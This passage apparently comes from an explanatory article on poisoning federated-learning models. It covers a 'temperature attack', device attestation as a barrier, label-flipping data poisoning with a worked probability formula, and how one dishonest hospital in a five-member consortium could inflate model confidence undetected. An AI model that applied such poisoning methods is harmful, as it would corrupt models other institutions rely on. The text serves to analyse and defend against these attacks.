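The most direct barrier on phones is attestation, in which a device proves to a server that its operating system and app are genuine and unmodified. Android's version was called SafetyNet when *Back to the Drawing Board* was published. The temperature attack requires modified training code, so an attacker would have to defeat this check on every phone used in the attack. Attestation can also exclude simulated phones.

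Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that production systems already have such protection. They argue that if an attacker can run millions of fake accounts, the company should fix its attestation before it uses federated learning. Mozaffari and colleagues agree that fake clients couldn't enter a system like Gboard in large numbers, but they consider apps built on third-party code more vulnerable. The sceptics' numbers therefore apply best to a few well-defended systems. A traffic-camera network with 1,000 devices and no client verification is a much easier target.

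Attestation doesn't check whether the data on a device are true. Lee and colleagues suggest that future work should study attackers who imitate the temperature attack through false data or labels alone, and the two-class model shows why this might work. Suppose that class A is correct for 70% of a certain kind of input, and malicious clients label every such example as A. The model's probability then settles at

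P + ρ(1 − P)

With ρ = 0.25 the probability is 77.5%, a larger shift than the temperature attack causes, and the predicted class stays the same. Random labels would instead lower the probability to 65%. In practice each example is different, so an attacker would have to guess which labels to change, for instance by replacing them with another model's predictions.

Data poisoning does not require breaking into phones, and Shejwalkar and colleagues think an attacker could carry it out on ten times as many phones as an attack that does. But even at their limit of 0.1% of clients, data poisoning would shift a true value of 70% only to 70.03%. Attestation therefore matters most when an attacker could otherwise obtain several percent of the clients.

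### One hospital out of five

By contrast, when a few institutions train a model together, an attacker doesn't need to recruit other clients. If five equally weighted hospitals take part, each holds 20% of the weight in every round. One dishonest hospital can raise confidence from a correct 90% to 96.1% in the two-class model, and confidence has no chance to recover because that hospital takes part in every round.

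Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning unlikely here too, because institutions have contracts with each other and professionally maintained software. A member that poisoned the model would risk its contract, and one that hacked another member would risk prosecution. An outside attacker would have to break into a large organisation and stay undetected, since the attacks they consider adapt to the model in every round. They contrast this with ordinary data breaches, in which intruders steal information and leave without changing the systems. They did not test these arguments, since their experiments with institutions covered only data poisoning, which had no effect.

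The temperature attack weakens the argument that an attacker must stay inside. An intruder or a dishonest employee would need to change only two training settings, and the change would remain in effect until someone noticed it. The deterrent is also weaker if the partners measure only accuracy, because they may never learn that anything is wrong.

If a consortium finds a shift in confidence, it has only a few members to examine. It can compare their training logs and settings, or retrain the model without each hospital in turn, which takes five extra runs. Intent would be harder to establish, since some published methods recommend unusual training temperatures for honest reasons. The consortium could avoid disputes over intent by fixing the temperature and learning rate in its agreement and requiring every member to record the settings it used.
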